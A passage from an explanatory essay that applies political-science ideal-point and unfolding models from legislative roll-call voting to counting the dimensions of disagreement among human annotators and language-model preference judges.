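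A direct test would be to ask a model to judge several pairs within one conversation and repeat this in many fresh conversations. If the model draws a ranking at the start of each conversation and keeps it, choices from the same conversation should vary together, and their covariances could show how many dimensions separate the rankings. However, the model might also repeat an earlier choice to stay consistent with its previous answers. Asking about different items that the proposed components treat in the same way would reduce this problem. For instance, if the model protects a child over an executive, it should also be more likely to protect a pregnant woman over a doctor in the same conversation.

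## Assumptions about legislators that fail for annotators and models

Political scientists built scaling models for legislatures, where a few hundred people at most vote in public on the same bills. Annotators and language models work in very different conditions. Some of the differences hide real dimensions of disagreement, and others add dimensions unrelated to taste.

| Assumption about legislators | What raters do instead | Usual effect on the count |
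|---|---|---|
| Most members vote on most bills | Each rater judges a few pairs, often unshared | Lower |
| Votes express considered positions | Some answers are close to random | Higher with a fixed eigenvalue threshold, lower with stricter rules |
| Bills have no correct answer | One response is often simply better | Higher, because care or skill looks like a dimension |
| A position means the same on every vote | Tastes can depend on the subject | Higher |
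| Each member has one ordering of the options | A rater may switch between orderings | Lower if the switches come at every choice |
| Errors are independent | Judges share base models, and people share guidelines | Higher |
| The chance of a yea rises or falls steadily along the scale | Some responses appeal to both extremes | Higher |

### Votes on the same questions

Members of Congress miss few votes. *A Novel Class of Unfolding Models for Binary Preference Data* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2023) analysed votes in the House of Representatives from 1987 to 2022, excluding members who missed more than 40% of votes and treating the remaining gaps as random. The same cutoff would exclude almost every rater in MultiPref, where the average rater judged less than 2% of the pairs.

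Large gaps in a table of raters' choices can lower the number of dimensions needed to reproduce it. Suppose one group of raters judges only pairs that differ in length, another judges only pairs that differ in warmth, and raters' taste for length is unrelated to their taste for warmth. A model with one number per rater can reproduce every choice, even though preferences vary along two dimensions, because the number can represent taste for length in the first group and taste for warmth in the second. Without noise, deleting cells from a table never increases the number of dimensions needed to reproduce the rest.

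Anchor pairs, which every rater judges, would connect the groups. Political scientists link state and federal legislatures through shared people rather than shared pairs, and assume that these people hold the same positions in both (Moser, Rodríguez and Lofland, *Multiple Ideal Points*, 2021).

Huang and Gu prove that a scaling method can work on very sparse tables. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of filled cells can be as small as 1/*n*, where *n* is the smaller of the number of raters and the number of pairs. But the logarithmic factors are so large that with 1,000 raters, 1,000 pairs and a single dimension, the theorem requires far more than log⁴(1,000), or about 2,300, choices per rater, when there are only 1,000 pairs to judge. The method may work with much less data, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also assumes that the gaps are random.

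Missing votes aren't always random in legislatures either. Sosa, Luque and Valero (2025), in *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia*, count 147 people who held the Colombian Senate's 102 seats between 2006 and 2010. Many senators resigned or lost their seats in a scandal over links to illegal paramilitary groups. Those involved tended to side with the governing coalition, so which votes are missing depends partly on politics.

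### Random answers

A legislator's vote is public, and voters or party leaders may ask for reasons. Lei and Rodriguez therefore assume that most members are nearly certain how they will vote on most bills. The small retest in which people repeated only 68% of their choices suggests that annotators are much less consistent.

Random answers can raise or lower the estimated number of dimensions, depending on the method. Suppose 1,000 raters judge the same 100 pairs by flipping a coin each time. The correlations between pairs are zero in theory, but in a finite sample some are slightly positive and others slightly negative. Random matrix theory predicts that the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix will spread between about 0.47 and 1.73. About 47 of the 100 would be above 1, so the common rule of keeping every eigenvalue above 1 would count them all as dimensions, even though the data are pure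 noise. Parallel analysis would find roughly none. Cross-validation would also favour a model with no dimensions, since nothing predicts the held-out answers.

When raters do have tastes, random answers can keep the stricter rules from detecting them. In a table of this size, a dimension can be distinguished from noise only if its eigenvalue, calculated from the true correlations, is above 1 + √(100/1,000), or about 1.32. Suppose a weak taste affects ten evenly split pairs and gives the answers to any two of them a correlation of 0.06. Its eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.06 = 1.54, so a researcher could detect it. If everyone answers 30% of the questions at random, each correlation shrinks by a factor of 0.7², to about 0.03. The eigenvalue falls to 1.26, which is too low to detect.

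Raters who make up an answer on the spot may still follow a habit. Some might pick the response with headings whenever they have no opinion, while others pick the one they read last. These habits would form a dimension that predicts choices well, even under cross-validation. Changing the order or formatting of the responses will expose a habit, but repeating the same pairs won't, because the rater will probably repeat the habit too.

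Some recorded votes in Congress also have little to do with policy. House members can demand a vote on approving the journal, a summary of the previous day's business. According to Lei and Rodriguez, none of the 472 journal votes between 1991 and 2016 failed, and the voting patterns were highly idiosyncratic.

### Pairs with a better response

A bill usually reaches a recorded vote because legislators want different things, and there is no right answer to look up. In many preference pairs, however, one response is more accurate or more complete, and nearly all attentive raters would choose it. The main difference between raters may then be how carefully they read.

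Suppose 80% of raters read the responses and pick the better one nine times out of ten, while the other 20% choose at random. Overall, raters pick the better response 82% of the time. A rater who chose well on one pair is more likely to be attentive, and so more likely to choose well on the next. The covariance between any two answers is 0.8 × 0.2 × (0.9 − 0.5)² = 0.0256, which gives a correlation of 0.17. With 100 pairs, the first factor accounts for about 18% of the variation, even though all the raters who read the responses want the same thing. By comparison, the strongest dimension in the most widely used Belgian opinion test explained 14%.

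When a factor reflects how carefully people annotate, those at one end nearly always choose the better response and those at the other choose it half the time, but nobody consistently prefers the worse one. A difference in values puts people on both sides of 50%, as with Ruth and Paul, who reliably make opposite choices about length.

One repair is to give each rater a sensitivity to shared quality, as the item response models for language-model judges do, alongside a position on the dimensions of disagreement. The score gap of rater *i* on pair *j* is then

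$$g_{ij}=s_i m_j+\boldsymbol\beta_j\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_i$$

where *m*ⱼ is the gap in quality and *s*ᵢ is the rater's sensitivity to it. Like any two features that vary together, quality and style are hard to separate if one closely follows the other. The dataset therefore needs pairs of equal quality that differ in style, and pairs of equal style that differ in quality.

### Tastes that change with the subject

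Congress votes on farming, defence and taxes, and a standard one-dimensional model gives each member the same position on all of them. Moser and colleagues relax this assumption. They sort House votes into subjects and let a member's ideal point depend on the subject *k*(*j*) of vote *j*:

$$P(\text{yea})=\Phi\big(\boldsymbol\beta_j\cdot\boldsymbol\theta_{i,k(j)}-\alpha_j\big)$$

The model estimates which members, called stayers, keep the same position across subjects. Without stayers, the scales for different subjects would not be comparable. If everyone were free to move, we could reverse all the positions on defence and the sign of β for every defence vote without changing any prediction. We could not then distinguish a member who was on the left on farming and on the right on defence from one who was on the left on both.

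Chatbot prompts cover a much wider range of subjects than bills do. One rater may want short answers about programming and long ones about history, while another may want the reverse. If raters' preferences for length on the two subjects are unrelated, they disagree along two dimensions even though the responses differ in only one feature. With ten subjects, there could be ten dimensions. That count would be correct, but calling any one of those dimensions "length" would be misleading.

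Applying the same repair to raters takes a lot of data. The median PRISM rater made 19 choices, or about four per subject if they were spread over five subjects. The median Community Alignment rater made 67, which is still only about 13 per subject. Estimating how much raters move between subjects on average, using data from many raters, is more realistic than identifying each stayer.

Rankings of responses to a single prompt can't show that a dimension of disagreement is real. Zeitlin and Coupette (2025), in *Real Preferences under Arbitrary Norms*, prove for a broad family of distance measures that any rankings of *m* options by *n* people fit into a space with min(*n*, *m* − 1) dimensions, in which everyone ranks nearer options higher. For four responses to one prompt, three dimensions are always enough, even if people rank the responses at random. A researcher therefore has to test whether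 the dimension predicts choices on other prompts.

A rater's tastes can also change while the subject stays the same. Some language models seem to use several orderings of the same items. If the ordering can change at every choice, the effect is like noise and lowers the count of dimensions. Suppose, as before, that half the judges choose the longer answer with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. If each judge follows the opposite taste a quarter of the time, these probabilities become 0.7 and 0.3, and the covariance between a judge's choices on two comparisons drops from 0.16 to 0.04.

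If one ordering lasts for a whole conversation, a researcher who treats each conversation as a separate rater makes the opposite mistake. If a single judge favoured long answers in three quarters of conversations and short answers in the rest, the conversations would have a covariance of 0.12 and look like a divided population, even though they all came from one rater.

Legislators and court judges change too, but usually slowly. In their analysis of the US Supreme Court, Lei and Rodriguez let each justice's position drift from term to term. The correlation between positions *t* terms apart is ρᵗ, and they start by assuming that ρ is about 0.9, which implies a correlation of 0.35 after ten terms. If a language model's ordering is set afresh in each conversation, its consecutive conversations are no more alike than distant ones. A better statistical model for this case would give each conversation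 its own position around a fixed average for the language model.

### Ten judges with shared errors

Once a standard roll-call model has taken members' positions into account, it treats their remaining errors as independent. The same assumption makes panels of judges attractive, because independent errors tend to cancel out. If *n* judges have errors with variance σ² and every two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's average error is

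$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\big(1+(n-1)\rho\big)$$

The panel is therefore only as reliable as a smaller number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent judges. A thousand such judges are equivalent to just under two. This calculation applies to averages of scores, and a majority vote behaves similarly but not identically.

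Errors that all judges share equally make the panel agree on wrong answers, but they don't create a dimension of disagreement. Errors that only some judges share can distort a count of dimensions.

Suppose ten judges have identical tastes, but five come from one base model and five from another. Half the variance of each judge's error comes from its base model, and the other half is unique to that judge. Errors then have a correlation of 0.5 within each family and zero between families. If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the covariance matrix has two eigenvalues of 3 and eight of 0.5. Subtracting the average removes one of the large eigenvalues, and the other accounts for 3/7, or 43%, of the remaining variation. A scree plot would show one large eigenvalue and eight small ones, which is what a researcher would expect from a single strong dimension. In general, *f* equally large families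 can produce *f* − 1 false dimensions.

Hiding random cells of the table, as Marble and Tyler did with roll calls, won't show whether judges in a family share a lasting preference, such as for long answers, or only unrelated mistakes on individual pairs. When one judge's score for a pair is hidden, the scores of the other four judges in its family still help to predict it. Researchers need to hide entire pairs and predict the scores from the text of the responses. The prediction will work on new pairs only if the judges share a lasting preference.

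Guidelines can have the same effect on people. One labelling company might tell its raters to penalise every unsupported claim, while another tells them to reward helpful guesses. A scaling model would find a dimension that separates the companies and predicts choices on new pairs, but that dimension would describe the instructions, not the raters' own preferences. Giving each set of guidelines to randomly chosen raters from both companies would show whether the instructions or the raters' preferences explain the difference.

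### Both ends against the middle

In a standard model with squared distances, the chance of a yea vote rises or falls steadily from one end of the scale to the other. But sometimes legislators at both ends vote against those in the middle.

*Ends Against the Middle* (Duck-Mayr and Montgomery, 2023) gives the example of a 2015 Supreme Court case about a Maryland tax. The majority struck the tax down because it discriminated against trade between states. The conservative justices Scalia and Thomas dissented because they rejected the legal doctrine behind the ruling. The liberal justices Ginsburg and Kagan also dissented, but they accepted the doctrine and thought it shouldn't forbid this tax. A standard model gives the case an almost flat curve, as if ideology had nothing to do with the votes.

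Votes that unite both ends can also lead a model to put extreme members in the wrong place. In the House of 2019–2021, the left-wing Democrats known as the Squad sometimes joined Republicans in voting against their own party. The standard model used by Lei and Rodriguez therefore ranked them as centrists. Models that allow both ends to vote together ranked them among the most liberal Democrats.

Lei and Rodriguez's model has one position for a yea, ζ, and two for a nay, ψ₁ and ψ₂, on either side of it. One nay position can stand for the current policy and the other for a more radical bill that some members would rather have. With Gumbel noise, the probability of a yea is

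$$P(\text{yea})=\frac{e^{-(\theta-\zeta)^2}}{e^{-(\theta-\psi_1)^2}+e^{-(\theta-\zeta)^2}+e^{-(\theta-\psi_2)^2}}$$

If the bill is at 0 and the nay positions are at −2 and 2, a member at 0 votes yea 96% of the time, members at −1 and 1 vote yea 50% of the time, and members at −2 and 2 vote yea 2% of the time. Moving one nay position very far away restores the ordinary rising curve, so the model can also describe normal party-line votes.

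These are called unfolding models. The older version that Duck-Mayr and Montgomery use splits each answer in two, so that people can disagree with a statement "from below" or "from above", and then adds the two probabilities to get the probability of the recorded answer. Both versions fit voting in Congress better than a standard model. Lei and Rodriguez's version did so in all 18 Houses they studied, even after a penalty for its extra complexity. They later extended it in *Logit unfolding choice models for binary data* (2024) to allow for occasional very surprising votes. The gain in surveys can be small. On ten statements about immigration, Duck-Mayr and Montgomery's model correctly predicted 45% of answers on a five-point scale, compared with 43% for a standard model.

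Ignoring these curves tends to raise the number of factors found. Vanschuur and Kiers (1994), in *Why Factor-Analysis Often Is the Incorrect Model for Analyzing Bipolar Concepts*, report that factor analysis often finds an artificial extra factor in data that fit a one-dimensional unfolding model. A single scale with two opposite ends can therefore appear as two separate, weakly related factors. *Measuring bipolar constructs but finding monopolar factors* supports this explanation with 298 people's answers to questions about their well-being.

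Response length could produce the same effect. A medium-length answer might be paired with one that gives the result in a sentence and then explains it at great length. People who like short answers can stop after the first sentence, and people who like long ones can read everything, so both may prefer the second response. People in between may prefer the first. Suppose the four invented raters have positions on length of 2, 1, −1 and −2, with squares of 4, 1, 1 and 4. Subtracting the average from the squares gives 1.5, −1.5, −1.5 and 1.5, which is not a multiple of the original positions. So a linear model needs two dimensions if the raters also judge ordinary pairs, even though one number per rater determines all their choices.

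When people rate a single response, those who want a shorter answer and those who want a longer one can both give a medium answer a low score. Ordinary pairwise comparisons don't cause this problem. If one answer has 200 words and the other has 500, anyone whose ideal length is below 350 words will tend to prefer the shorter one, and everyone else the longer one.

A reward model could handle the mixed response by scoring its short and long versions separately and using the higher score for each rater. Adding more linear dimensions instead often fails to fix the poor fit and makes the results harder to interpret, according to Lei and Rodriguez (2026). Sosa and colleagues placed Colombian senators on a circle, where the two extremes can be neighbours. Both their circular model and their ordinary one separated the opposition from everyone else rather than ordering senators from left to right.

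A researcher could also make the reverse mistake of treating a true second dimension as an unfolding effect. Duck-Mayr and Montgomery simulated two-dimensional votes by 100 people on 400 questions, and their model recovered the first dimension. They accept that the model could produce this error if the second dimension were linked to extremity, for example if the most extreme members were also the least loyal to their party. Similarly, raters with strong tastes might be stricter in general.

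### What takes the place of party

Political parties may be the main reason Congress looks one-dimensional. In *Polarization and Ideology*, Aldrich, Montgomery and Sparks (2014) simulated legislatures of 101 members and 525 votes with 1 to 20 true dimensions. They divided members into two parties, varied how far apart the parties were on one to four dimensions, and applied W-NOMINATE to the votes.

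When the parties had the same average positions, the results looked low-dimensional only if the true number of dimensions was low. As the parties moved apart, one dimension explained most of the votes, whether the true number was 1, 7 or 15. A gap of three standard deviations between the party averages was enough to make the simulations look like the real Senate, although the effect was weaker if the parties differed on only one dimension. Even the Senate of 1959–1961, perhaps the least polarised since the Second World War, had a gap of roughly that size.

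Suppose members' positions on 15 issues are independent within each party, with a variance of 1, and the party averages are 3 apart on four of the issues. Across the whole legislature, the direction from one party's average to the other's has a variance of 1 + 4 × 1.5² = 10, while the other 14 directions each have a variance of 1. A member's party is therefore a strong predictor of their positions on all four issues, even though those positions are independent within each party.

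Aldrich and colleagues therefore scaled each party separately. In the simulations, this came close to the true number of dimensions. When they did the same for the Senate of 1945–2010, the strong trend towards a single dimension almost vanished. They conclude that the parties probably moved apart while the number of underlying issues stayed much the same. This casts some doubt on the single dimension that Marble and Tyler found in the Senate, since they analyzed both parties together. Aldrich and colleagues' evidence isn't conclusive, though, because they judged the number of dimensions by comparing how well models fit, without a formal test. If party were the only real structure and everything else were chance, scaling the parties separately would still produce several weak dimensions.

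They also cite research on legislatures without strong parties. In the Confederate Congress, the stable, low-dimensional voting pattern familiar from the US Congress disappeared. Individually recruited annotators resemble Confederate legislators more than modern senators, because no party leader tells them how to choose. Finding few dimensions among annotators would therefore be better evidence of a shared taste than finding equally few in the Senate, if the data were equally complete.

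Language-model judges that share a base model or training dataset are the nearest equivalent of a party. A mixed panel may divide even more strongly between people and models. The ten reward models that ranked the greatest things in the world agreed much more with one another than with the human ranking. If people and models were scaled together, the first dimension could mainly capture this contrast and make the differences between people look minor. Scaling the people and each family of models separately would avoid this.

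Party leaders influence which disagreements appear in legislative votes by setting the agenda. In preference data, the choice of prompts, the models that write the responses, and any later filter, such as HelpSteer2's, have a similar effect. Scaling groups separately can't recover a disagreement that a filter has removed, so researchers need to count dimensions before filtering the data.
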